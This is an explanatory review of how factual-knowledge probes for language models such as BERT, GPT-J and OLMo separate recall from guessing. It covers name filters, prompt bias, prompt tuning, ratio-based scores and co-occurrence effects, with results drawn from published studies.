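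Even with a perfect control, the filter would identify questions where BERT could have guessed the answer from the name, without showing whether it did. Jean Marais was a famous actor, so BERT may well have stored his native language as well as having the hint from "Jean", but the filter deletes the question either way. Poerner and colleagues say only that a correct answer to such a question is insufficient evidence of factual knowledge. LAMA-UHN therefore doesn't estimate how much BERT knows, because deleting questions to exclude guesses can also exclude facts that BERT has stored.

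They are less careful about the questions that remain. If BERT associates neither part of a name with French and still answers "French" correctly, they treat this as sufficient evidence of knowledge. But the filter only removes questions whose name clues it detects, so a missed clue, prompt bias or co-occurrence could still lead a model to answer "French".

### What the filters miss

The string filter can miss clues and can also remove questions that contain none. It catches the Australian Senate because "Australian" contains "Australia", but it would keep a question about the Italian Senate because "Italian" doesn't contain "Italy". It would also delete a question about a man called Jerome who was born in Rome, because "Jerome" contains "rome".

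The person-name filter applies only to people. A French film title is a strong hint that the film is in French, yet LAMA-UHN retains 841 of the 856 questions about a work's original language, and BERT-base still answered 43.5% of them correctly. The scores don't show how many of those answers came from the titles.

Saynova and colleagues give a better idea of how much the filters miss. They tested GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters, on invented people, places and organisations, so it can't have stored anything about them. They looked at answers the model repeated across at least five rewordings of a question. Their filters, which include adapted versions of the two behind LAMA-UHN, found no clue in 1,771 cases. Since recall was impossible, the model must have been relying on something the filters had missed.

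More than half of these cases (938) were statements about which country or region an invented city is the capital of. The person-name filter doesn't apply to cities, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that the model guesses the country from the sound or spelling of the city's name. Another 790 concerned birthplaces and citizenship, where the filter does apply. For example, the model linked "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec. In a few cases it seems to have confused an invented person with a real one. It gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Asking where the name is common wouldn't reveal this kind of name clue.

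The filter relies on BERT's associations between names and countries. For Harumi Inoue, BERT linked "Harumi" with Japan but didn't have Japan among its top three countries for "Inoue", although Inoue is one of the most common surnames there. If her first name had been Anna, the filter would probably have kept the question. Another model might link "Inoue" with Japan and easily guess the answer.

This makes it risky to compare models on LAMA-UHN. The filter removes the questions that BERT in particular could guess, so it is likely to lower BERT's score more than the score of a model with different associations. KnowBert seems to use names at least sometimes, since it took Ceccaldi for a native speaker of Italian and Lopez for a native speaker of Spanish. Yet its score on native language fell only from 73.3% to 72.2% after the person-name filter. Perhaps it uses names differently from BERT,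 or perhaps those examples are atypical. The filter can't show which explanation is right, because it is based on BERT's associations.

### Looking the answer up

If BERT fails on a question, one possible reason is that its training text never contained the answer. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, tested a system that can consult Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. They went through Wikipedia in advance, hid one word at a time, and stored BERT's vector for the gap together with the missing word. To answer a question, the system does the following:

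1. It selects the subject's own Wikipedia article, or up to three articles from a keyword search if there isn't one.
2. It computes BERT's vector for the blank in the question and finds the 128 stored gaps in those articles with the most similar vectors.
3. It gives each word that filled one of these gaps a probability, which is higher the closer the match.
4. It averages these probabilities with BERT's own, giving the lookup a weight of 0.3 and BERT 0.7.

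For "Hans Gefors was born in ____", BERT's first three answers were Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen. These are reasonable guesses for someone with a Scandinavian name, but the correct answer is Stockholm. The lookup put virtually all its probability on Stockholm, which was enough to make it the combined system's first choice.

BERT-kNN scored 39.4% on LAMA and 34.8% on LAMA-UHN. The BERT-base model inside it, which ignores capital letters and so differs slightly from the one above, scored 27.7% and 20.6% on its own. The difference was greatest on Google-RE, where BERT alone scored 9.8% and the lookup alone scored 51.1%. So BERT had been trained on text that contained many of these facts, and its own vectors could help find that text, but it couldn't produce the facts without it.

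Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT's knowledge is mainly based on guessing. Their Google-RE result doesn't establish this, since it concerns questions BERT got wrong, and a model can fail to recall many facts while recalling others. In a more relevant test in the same paper, they collected 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, well after BERT's release. BERT got 18.8% of them right, compared with 29.1% on T-REx.

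This is a rough version of the deletion test that relies on new subjects instead of deleting information. If BERT had no information about them, guesses of all kinds, including those from names, were enough for a score almost two thirds as high as the one on T-REx. The comparison is only approximate, because older pages may already have mentioned some of the subjects and the new facts cover 32 relations in a different mixture. But unlike the loss of points on LAMA-UHN, the 18.8% directly measures how well BERT does on facts that it mostly can't have stored.

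### LAMA-UHN after 2020

For a few years LAMA-UHN was a standard test for knowledge-enhanced models, which researchers train on facts from a knowledge base as well as on ordinary text. *CoLAKE* (2020) and *DKPLM* (2021) each present such a model with the same name as the paper. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhen, Shang and colleagues, 2022) collects the scores. The table also includes the scores that *CoLAKE* reports for plain BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

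| Model | Google-RE, all | Google-RE, filtered | T-REx, all | T-REx, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.4% | 5.7% | 32.5% | 23.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.3% | 2.2% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| KEPLER-Wiki | 7.3% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 16.5% |
| CoLAKE | 9.5% | 4.9% | 28.8% | 20.4% |
| DKPLM | 10.8% | 5.4% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| K-Adapter | 7.0% | 3.7% | 29.1% | 23.0% |

Every model lost roughly half its score on Google-RE, where two of the three relations are places of birth and death. On T-REx, the models lost between a fifth and a third. Extra training on facts made little difference to these proportions. K-Adapter lost the least on T-REx, but its training data included part of the T-REx collection, which the questions come from.

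Plain BERT-base also did better than all the knowledge-enhanced models in all four columns. The added facts may still have helped, since CoLAKE and DKPLM build on RoBERTa and both improved on it. *CoLAKE* and *DKPLM* attribute RoBERTa's low scores to its larger vocabulary. If they are right, part of the difference between the models comes from how they divide up text rather than from their factual knowledge. Zhen and colleagues took the lower scores on LAMA-UHN as a sign that it measures knowledge better than LAMA does. It does remove many easy points, but the birthplace results suggest that it also removes some questions that are easy for other reasons.

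*Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of factual probing by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, lists LAMA-UHN as one of 44 datasets in the field. No one seems to have published LAMA-UHN scores for the large models of 2025 and 2026, though people may still use it. A good reason not to reuse the old question set unchanged is that its selection of questions reflects which names gave BERT clues to the answers.

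Saynova and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) rebuilt the filters for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. Their person-name filter queries the model under test instead of BERT, uses the whole name instead of its parts, and considers the top ten answers instead of the top three. It also compares these answers with the answer the model actually gave, not with the correct one, so it can flag wrong guesses as well as right ones. In their data, for example, "Japan" as the citizenship of Hirashima Hideyoshi, an invented person, counts as an answer based on the name.

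The BEAR test, still in use in 2026, also filters names by spelling. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses invented names to limit the influence of associations from training, and compares the results with those for real names.

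## Clues in the wording of the question

LAMA-UHN removes questions whose subject names help with the answer, but the wording of a question can also favour some answers. Xu, Peng and colleagues found in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) that BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% in "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion", a sentence that names no subject. This effect, called prompt bias, isn't a fault in itself, since London is a better guess than Lugano for the birthplace of an unnamed person. But it raises a model's score on a test where the favoured answers are common, and it can lead the model to a wrong answer about a subject it has some information about.

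### Taking the subject away

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested which answers the wording alone produces by hiding the subject as well as the answer. For example, "Steve Jobs was born in ____" became "____ was born in ____". BERT-large's probabilities for the second blank form the prompt-only distribution.

They then put the subjects back and counted how often BERT-large gave each answer. In more than half of the relations, these counts correlated with the prompt-only distribution at above 0.6. This was true for LAMA's hand-written wordings, for those mined from text, and for those found by an automatic search.

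On LAMA, a match of this kind could be harmless, because a model that knows the facts will also say "London" often if many of the people were born there. Cao and colleagues therefore made the comparison on a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. They sampled facts for LAMA's 41 relations from Wikidata, grouped them by answer, cut groups above the median size down to the median, and deleted those below it. If a sample contained 90 people born in London, 40 in Paris and 10 in Oslo, for example, the final set would have 40 born in London, 40 in Paris and none in Oslo. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as the part of LAMA they compared it with.

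| Average over relations, BERT-large | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the commonest true answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Questions covered by the five commonest true answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Questions covered by the model's five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Precision at 1 | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The true answers are far more evenly spread in WIKI-UNI, but BERT-large's predictions hardly changed. For about half of the questions in each relation, it still gave one of its five most frequent answers. Those five can be correct for at most 7.78% of the questions, so it must have answered at least 44% incorrectly with one of them. RoBERTa-large behaved the same way, and its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

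Cao and colleagues say BERT does "guided guessing", meaning that it draws answers from the distribution it produces from the prompt alone, with moderate guidance from the subject. They conclude that the earlier good results were mainly due to prompts whose bias happened to fit the answers in LAMA.

### How much the subject still contributes

The WIKI-UNI results are strong evidence of prompt bias, but they also show its limits. Answers in WIKI-UNI are all equally common, so a model that ignores the subject can't do better than always giving the same answer, which would score 1.68% on average. BERT-large scored 16.47%, almost ten times as much, so at least 14.8 points of its score must depend on information from the subject.

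This is compatible with the high correlations, because they compare totals. If a test asks about 50 people born in London and 50 born in Paris, and a model gives each city as its answer 50 times, the totals match whether the model got every person right or every person wrong.

However, a model can use information from the subject without having stored a fact about it. Cao and colleagues balanced the answers without removing helpful names, so a model could still copy "BMW" from the name of a car. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, show how well names can predict answers even without a language model. They trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that learns which words in a name go with which answers, on Wikidata facts that don't appear in LAMA. It got 24.6% of LAMA's questions right, compared with 17.3% for always giving the most common answer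 in the training facts. On questions about manufacturers, the scores were 62.0% and 8.9%. On questions about which organisation something belongs to, they were 59.6% and 2.2%, apparently because the classifier had learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

So the 16.47% mixes recall and name cues in unknown proportions. LAMA-UHN has the opposite gap, since it filters names but leaves the answers unbalanced. According to Xu and colleagues, always giving the answer that the hand-written wording favours most would score 5.2% on LAMA and 4.9% on LAMA-UHN, so the name filters barely affect prompt bias.

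Those two numbers also count against the claim that prompt bias explains most of the original results. In the same set-up, BERT-base scored 37.1% on LAMA, about seven times what its favourite answers would have scored. Prompt bias can contribute less directly, by influencing the choice when the name leaves several answers open, but a model clearly can't answer many of LAMA's own questions from the wording alone.

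The fall from 30.36% to 16.47% also doesn't measure how many of the answers on LAMA were guesses. LAMA's facts come from a collection that links each one to a Wikipedia sentence, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled the facts in WIKI-UNI at random from Wikidata, so WIKI-UNI probably contains more facts that BERT never read. A model that recalled everything it could and guessed the rest would guess more often on WIKI-UNI, and its guesses would resemble the prompt-only distribution.

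### Why some wordings score higher

Researchers had already noticed that BERT's score depends heavily on the wording, and had developed ways of searching for better prompts. A higher score seemed to mean that the prompt retrieved more of what BERT knew. Cao and colleagues suspected that these prompts just had a bias that suited LAMA, and tested this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the same answers y, it is

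KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The divergence between the distribution of true answers and the probabilities based on the wording alone is zero if the two are identical. Suppose that half of the true answers to a question about religion are "Christian" and half "Muslim". If the wording alone gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. With 60% and 40%, it is 0.02.

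Cao and colleagues calculated the divergence between the prompt-only distribution and the true answers in LAMA. The hand-written prompts had an average divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36%. For the mined prompts, the figures were 10.40 and 39.49%, and for the automatically searched ones, 10.27 and 40.36%. Three averages aren't much to go on, but individual relations show the same pattern:

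| Relation | Wording | Precision | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | X used to work in Y | 11.01% | 19.07 |
| Work location | X was born in Y | 40.25% | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.00% | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | X returned to Y | 43.58% | 6.32 |
| What kind of thing X is | X is a Y | 30.15% | 22.98 |
| What kind of thing X is | X is a small Y | 52.60% | 13.98 |

The prompt that works best for predicting where people worked is about where they were born. It can hardly retrieve facts about workplaces better than a prompt about work would, and Cao and colleagues call this overfitting to the dataset.

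There is a more innocent explanation for part of the improvement, though. A prompt can reduce the divergence by matching how common each city is in LAMA, but also by making clear that the answer should be a city. "Used to work in" could just as well continue with "advertising". Similarly, "returned to" calls for a place name, like the answers in LAMA, while "X is Y citizen" doesn't.

Another experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this explanation. Before each question, they gave BERT-large ten solved examples of the same relation, none of which contained the right answer. Average precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. On citizenship it rose by 43 points, and the share of answers that were countries rose by 84 points. The examples helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a country, but not choose the correct one of that type. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer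 moved up in 33% of cases, stayed where it was in 35% and moved down in 31%.

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only candidates of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. BERT-large then scored 40.2% on LAMA with the mined prompts and 38.7% with the hand-written ones, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with nine in Cao and colleagues' results. The two papers may not have used exactly the same mined prompts, but most of the mined prompts' advantage seems to have come from indicating the type of answer, which a question can legitimately do.

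The case for overfitting is much stronger when researchers tune prompts on facts. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of the prompt with vectors that don't have to correspond to any word. For each relation, a program adjusts these vectors on 800 training facts so that BERT predicts the objects as well as possible, without changing BERT. On LAMA, this raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%.

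Zhong and colleagues checked whether the extra answers came from BERT by repeating the tuning on a network with the same structure but random parameters, which can't have stored any facts. OptiPrompt still got some of LAMA's questions right, mostly by finding vectors that made the network give the most common answer. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searches for real words instead of vectors. It got nothing right with the random network, but with the trained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in LAMA.

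Zhong and colleagues also split the questions into easy ones, which at least one control model fitted to the training facts could answer, and hard ones, which none of them could. OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 34 points on the 10,546 easy questions (75.6% against 41.5%) and by 9 on the 23,493 hard ones (33.0% against 24.3%). The smaller gain may be real retrieval, although the control models could have missed patterns in the training facts. On capital cities, where no common answer can help, OptiPrompt did worse than the hand-written prompts (59.6% against 68.0%).

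The result is much the same on WIKI-UNI, a dataset with balanced answers. With BERT-large and candidates limited to the right type, Xu and colleagues found that OptiPrompt led the hand-written prompts by 13.7 points on LAMA but by only 2.2 on WIKI-UNI. AutoPrompt led them by 4.8 points on LAMA but trailed them by 1.4 on WIKI-UNI.

### Subtracting what the wording contributes

Xu and colleagues correct the model's answers instead of balancing the test. They run the model twice, once with the subject and once with a mask marker in its place. They take the vector from which the model calculates its word scores in each run and subtract the second vector from the first. Because the scores are a linear function of the vector, this has nearly the same effect as dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the subject.

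For example, BERT-base gives "Christian" as the religion of Albanians. Suppose the probability of "Christian" is 90% without a subject and 50% for Albanians, while the probability of "Muslim" rises from 3% to 30%. (Only the 90% was measured.) "Christian" is still the most probable answer, but adding the subject has made it less likely, with a ratio of 50/90 = 0.56. The ratio for "Muslim" is 30/3 = 10, so the corrected answer is "Muslim", which is the correct answer in LAMA. Xu and colleagues report this change, and another from "Intel" to "Apple" as the developer of iChat.

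| Precision before and after correction | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written prompts | 37.1% → 32.4% | 27.2% → 22.5% | 20.0% → 24.2% |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 49.7% → 34.1% | 39.8% → 23.1% | 23.1% → 25.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written prompts | 51.9% → 48.4% | 46.7% → 43.5% | 27.5% → 31.9% |

The gains on WIKI-UNI mean that prompt bias had obscured useful information about some subjects. That information may still be a cue in the subject's name, such as the "i" in "iChat", which suggests Apple to anyone who has heard of the iPhone.

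Xu and colleagues see the losses on LAMA as the removal of undeserved points. Up to about 90% of the answers that the correction turned from right to wrong were ones that the wording favours. But the correction can also remove an answer that the model recalled. Suppose a subject's religion is Christianity, and naming the subject raises the probability of "Christian" from 90% to 95% and that of "Muslim" from 3% to 4%. The ratios are 1.06 and 1.33, and the correction picks the larger, so the corrected answer is "Muslim". If an answer is already very probable without the subject, its probability can't rise much, even when the model recalls the fact.

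In a further test, Xu and colleagues deleted the questions whose right answers were among those the model favoured because of the wording, and the correction then improved the scores on LAMA as well. This was almost bound to happen, because penalising the favoured answers does no harm when they are never right.

*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) corrects for object bias earlier, while a program is still tuning the prompt.

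### A ratio for each fact

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) score each fact separately in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*. Their Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR) compares the probability of the right object o, given the subject s and the relation r, with two baselines. The first, P(o | r), is the object's average probability for other subjects. The second, P(o | s), is its average probability after the same subject with other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a".

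Subject ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

Relation ratio = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR = √(subject ratio × relation ratio)

The probabilities cover several wordings of the relation and several names for each thing, so "dramatist" counts as well as "playwright". If KaRR is above 22, Dong and colleagues count the fact as known. The numbers in these examples are invented:

| Fact | P(o) given s and r | P(o) given r | P(o) given s | Subject ratio | Relation ratio | KaRR |
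|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Marais, native language, French | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 6 | 150 | 30 |
| A small island, continent, Antarctica | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 1 | 150 | 12 |
| Francesco Conti, birthplace, Florence | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The model is equally confident about French and Antarctica, but the Antarctica fact falls below the threshold because the island's name adds nothing to what the wording already suggests. Florence gets the highest KaRR although its probability is only 12%, so the model might well answer with another city. Subtracting the baseline P(o | r) instead of dividing by it can rank facts differently. Subtraction gives 0.50 for French and about 0.12 for Florence, which reverses their order. This contradicts Dong and colleagues' claim that the two methods would differ only in where the threshold lies.

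Dong and colleagues tested KaRR on false facts. They replaced the right objects with the answers GPT-2 XL was most likely to give without a subject, using only cases where this made the statement false. A good measure should count none of these as known. A measure that checks whether the object is among the model's top ten answers counted 64.3% of the false facts as known, but only about 17% of the true ones. KaRR also counted about 17% of the true facts as known, but only 1.9% of the false ones. Of 10,691 facts, KaRR counted 12.3% as known for GPT-2 XL and 23.1% for OPT-175B, which scored highest of the 20 models.

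KaRR therefore guards well against default answers, but it can't rule out name cues, and neither can Tiwari and colleagues' comparison with random openings. The test with false facts didn't check for name cues, because its false answers suited the wording rather than the name.

The threshold doesn't solve this problem either. Dong and colleagues set it at 22 so that the share of facts counted as known for GPT-2 XL would agree with human ratings, but the raters judged the model's answers to several prompts, and a consistent guess would have satisfied them. The formula also lets a high value of one ratio make up for a low value of the other. If the relation ratio is above 484, which is 22 squared, a fact counts as known even when naming the subject makes no difference. By default, the baselines come from only four sampled subjects or relations, so one unusual subject can change the score considerably.

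### Wording effects in recent models

Llama 2 7B, from 2023, appears to be the newest model with a published direct comparison of its factual answers with and without the subject in the question. Studies of later models show that wording still matters, but they mostly measure other effects.

Kissling and colleagues asked each question in five wordings and averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.3 to 5.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, and from 11.4 to 3.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. A model's confidence after a single wording therefore depends partly on that wording. But averaging can't remove a bias that all five wordings share, such as a preference for large cities in questions about birthplaces. They used the BEAR test, which limits the benefit of such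 a bias by balancing the answers, but they didn't measure the bias itself.

Other studies look at multiple-choice and yes/no questions, where the favourite may be a letter or a "no" instead of a city:

- *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports, as an initial finding, that models leaned towards whichever letter the instructions used as a sample answer.
- In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), changing a neutral choice between A and B into an English yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%. The models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement.
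- *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) measured how far the share of "yes" answers departed from one half in Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and found leanings in both directions, depending on the type of comparison and the dataset.

These results make it unlikely that prompt bias disappeared with BERT, but they don't show how many of a current model's correct factual answers come from that bias.

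A simple scoring rule can stop a bias toward "yes" or "no" from inflating a model's score on yes/no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) calculates accuracy separately for the questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and reports the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" would score zero. A model that gets 95% of the "yes" questions and 35% of the "no" questions right would score 35%, although the average of the two is 65%.

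## Words that often appear together

A language model can guess an answer from the wording of a question before the question names anyone. It can also guess from words that often appear with the subject in its training text, even if the text doesn't state the fact. For example, Elazar and colleagues point out that Chicago is the place that appears most often with Barack Obama in BERT's training text, but he was born in Honolulu. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" may have learned that the two names often appear together without learning where he was born.

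The names "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear in the same passages, which is an example of subject–object co-occurrence. Unlike a name cue, a model can learn this link only from texts that mention Obama. Pattern–object co-occurrence links an answer to a phrase, as when "London" often follows "was born in". A model can learn this kind of link without any text about Obama, and it is a likely source of prompt bias.

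### Three hypotheses and a causal graph

Elazar and colleagues tested three explanations for the answers that masked language models give:

- Exact match: the model has memorised a sentence from the training text and repeats the object in it.
- Pattern–object co-occurrence: the model gives the object that appears most often with the phrase, whatever the subject.
- Subject–object co-occurrence: the model gives the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the relation.

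Retraining the models on altered text was too expensive, so the researchers used the existing text and models to estimate what would happen if different words appeared together most often.

They first drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would directly change the second. In their graph, the facts about a subject determine how often each object appears with it. The facts, these counts and the phrases available for each relation determine which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model, and the model and the question together produce the answer.

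The subject–object hypothesis says that a model favours an object because it is the subject's most frequent companion. But simply comparing the most frequent companions with other objects would be misleading. They also tend to have high counts, and a pair with a high count appears in more sentences from which the model could learn the fact. The count is therefore a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Elazar and colleagues adjust for it with the backdoor formula:

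P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

X is whether the object is the word that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that object as its answer. Z is the number of sentences that contain both subject and object, grouped into five bands from "0 or 1" to "more than 1,000". do(X) means that someone sets X rather than observing it. The formula compares objects within each band, then averages across bands, weighting each by its share of all cases.

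Suppose there were only two bands, with these invented numbers:

| Sentences with both words | Share of cases | Model gives the object, if it is the most frequent companion | Model gives the object, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–100 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 101–1,000 | 40% | 60% | 35% |

The adjusted probabilities are 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42% for the most frequent companions and 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20% for the other objects, so the effect is 22 percentage points. If 75% of the most frequent companions but only 25% of the other objects were in the higher band, a comparison that ignored the bands would give about 36 points.

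The confounder for the pattern–object hypothesis is whether the exact sentence appears in the training text. For exact match, the analysis adjusts for the phrase, the fact and the count.

They also wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations to test whether a model ignores the relation. An anti-pattern calls for the same type of answer as the original question, but the original answer is unlikely to fit. For example, the anti-pattern for "Safari is a product of ____" is "Safari was sold to ____". Apple appears with Safari most often, in 269 sentences, followed by Google in 256. The model answered "Apple" to the original and "Boeing" to the anti-pattern, so it wasn't just choosing the name that appears most often with Safari. For Paris, however, it answered "France" to both "Paris, the capital of ____" and "Paris is not the capital of ____".

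### How large the effects were

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to 32 models: the two standard versions of BERT, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, four sizes of a related model called ALBERT, and a version of RoBERTa that they trained on BERT's data. The effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
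| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base, average | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, range over four sizes | 4.24–6.32 | 3.10–8.15 | 13.95–16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Being the object that appears most often with the subject makes a word about 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's answer. Elazar and colleagues describe this by saying that 18.54% of the model's predictions are based on the object that appears most often with the subject. That overstates the result, because the number is an average over a set of questions that includes the anti-patterns, and the effect could be different on ordinary questions.

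The averages also combine relations with very different effects. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the subject–object effect was 57.7 points for manufacturers, 57.6 for capitals and 50.8 for continents, but only 1.9 for birthplaces and practically zero for occupations. Obama's birthplace clearly illustrates the idea, but the method found hardly any effect for birthplaces.

### What the estimates assume

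The method works only if the graph is right and the researchers have observed every variable that affects both cause and outcome. Elazar and colleagues call this a strong and untestable assumption. They did not calculate how much a hidden confounder could change the results, and leave that to later work.

The subject's name is a possible confounder. Every sentence that mentions the Fiat Multipla contains the word "Fiat", so "Fiat" is bound to be one of the words that appear with it most often. A model that copied "Fiat" from the name, whatever the question, would therefore seem to be relying on co-occurrence. The graph has no arrow from the form of the name to the answer. The effect was largest for manufacturers, and most of LAMA's manufacturer questions have the answer in the subject's name. Elazar and colleagues took their facts from the same collection, so name cues may account for a good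 part of that effect.

Some anti-patterns also depend on the word "not". A model could have stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France and still answer "France" to "Paris is not the capital of ____" because it overlooks the negation. The method would wrongly count this as reliance on co-occurrence. Anti-patterns without a negation, such as "was sold to", avoid this problem.

### Which words in a sentence matter

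A different way to study co-occurrence is to hide parts of a sentence and see which ones the model needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, did this with Wikipedia sentences that express known facts. One sentence gives the date on which Columbus died and describes him as an Italian explorer. They hid the date, asked the model to restore it, and then repeated the test with a few more words hidden:

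- the words that determine the answer, "Columbus" and "died";
- the words nearest to the blank, "died" and "was";
- the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer in Wikipedia, "Columbus" and "explorer";
- the same number of randomly chosen words, as a control.

The test used about 4.8 million samples, with an average of four words hidden in addition to the answer. The table shows how often three of the models restored the answer.

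| Words hidden besides the answer | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| Words that determine the answer | 22.1% | 28.3% | 23.0% |
| Nearest words | 2.7% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Words that co-occur most with it | 19.0% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Random words | 27.1% | 32.7% | 24.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on nearby and co-occurring words than on the words that determine the fact. The result for nearby words is hardly surprising. Even a model that had stored the fact would need to know whether the blank takes a date, a city or the rest of a phrase, and nearby words often show this.

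Comparing co-occurring words with the words that determine the fact is more relevant, but the difference is only three points for BERT-large and seven for RoBERTa-large. The two groups also share 44% of their words, including "Columbus" in the example. The words that determine the fact also include the subject's name, so a model that guessed from the name would appear to be using knowledge.

Li and colleagues then checked whether models that relied on the right words for a fact also did better on ordinary probe questions about it. For BERT-large, performance had a correlation of 0.14 with reliance on the words that determine the answer, −0.16 with reliance on nearby words, and about zero with reliance on co-occurring words. These correlations are weak, but the first was positive and the second negative in all 17 models tested. This suggests that a model that restores a word mainly from its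 neighbours has often learned the wording of the sentence, but not the fact in a form it can use elsewhere.

### Frequent companions in larger models

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) studied left-to-right models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. For each subject in the T-REx part of LAMA, Kang and Choi counted the documents in which it appeared with each possible answer.

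A simple rule always chooses, from the answers that occur in a relation, the one that appears most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the questions right, as many as GPT-J, the largest of the four models tested. The rule uses no information about the relation except the list of possible answers. A model could therefore get about 60% on this test without having learned how any subject is related to its answer.

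The models, whatever their size, were less accurate when the subject and the right answer rarely appeared together. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to substitute counts from the Pile because those models had different training data.

Further training on 70% of the LAMA facts raised the scores on the rest but didn't remove the pattern. The models had trouble even with facts from this extra training if the subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile. Kang and Choi also dropped the half of the training facts in which the answer appeared most consistently with the subject. This helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained, but made almost no difference on facts outside the training set.

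In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. For example, GPT-J gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia appears with it in 1,744. The model also gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died. Tokyo appears with Abe in 43 documents, and Kyoto in 14.

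That share rose to 95% for facts whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject. Part of this rise is expected, because when the right answer has a count near zero, almost any other answer will have a higher one. Google and Tokyo are also common answers to such questions in general, so prompt bias could have produced the same mistakes. Ruling that out would require checking how often GPT-J gives these answers for subjects that rarely appear with them.

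### Recall would also follow the counts

A correlation between accuracy and co-occurrence is weak evidence of guessing, because facts also make words appear together. "Ottawa" appears near "Canada" largely because Ottawa is Canada's capital. If many texts state a fact, its subject and object will often appear together, and a model that recalls facts should do best on those it has read most often. Accuracy would therefore rise with co-occurrence whether the model was recalling facts or choosing words that often appear near the subject.

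Recent work on models with public training data has the same difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They counted the documents in its training text that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. They treat the count as an estimate of how often the text states the fact, and the correlation as a sign of memorisation. Kang and Choi found much the same relationship but called it co-occurrence bias.

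Liu and colleagues also found many correct answers where the count was low. In Catalan, for example, the model got 384 facts right even though their counts were below the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are more common. Educated guesses based on names could also explain some of them, but the counts can't show how many.

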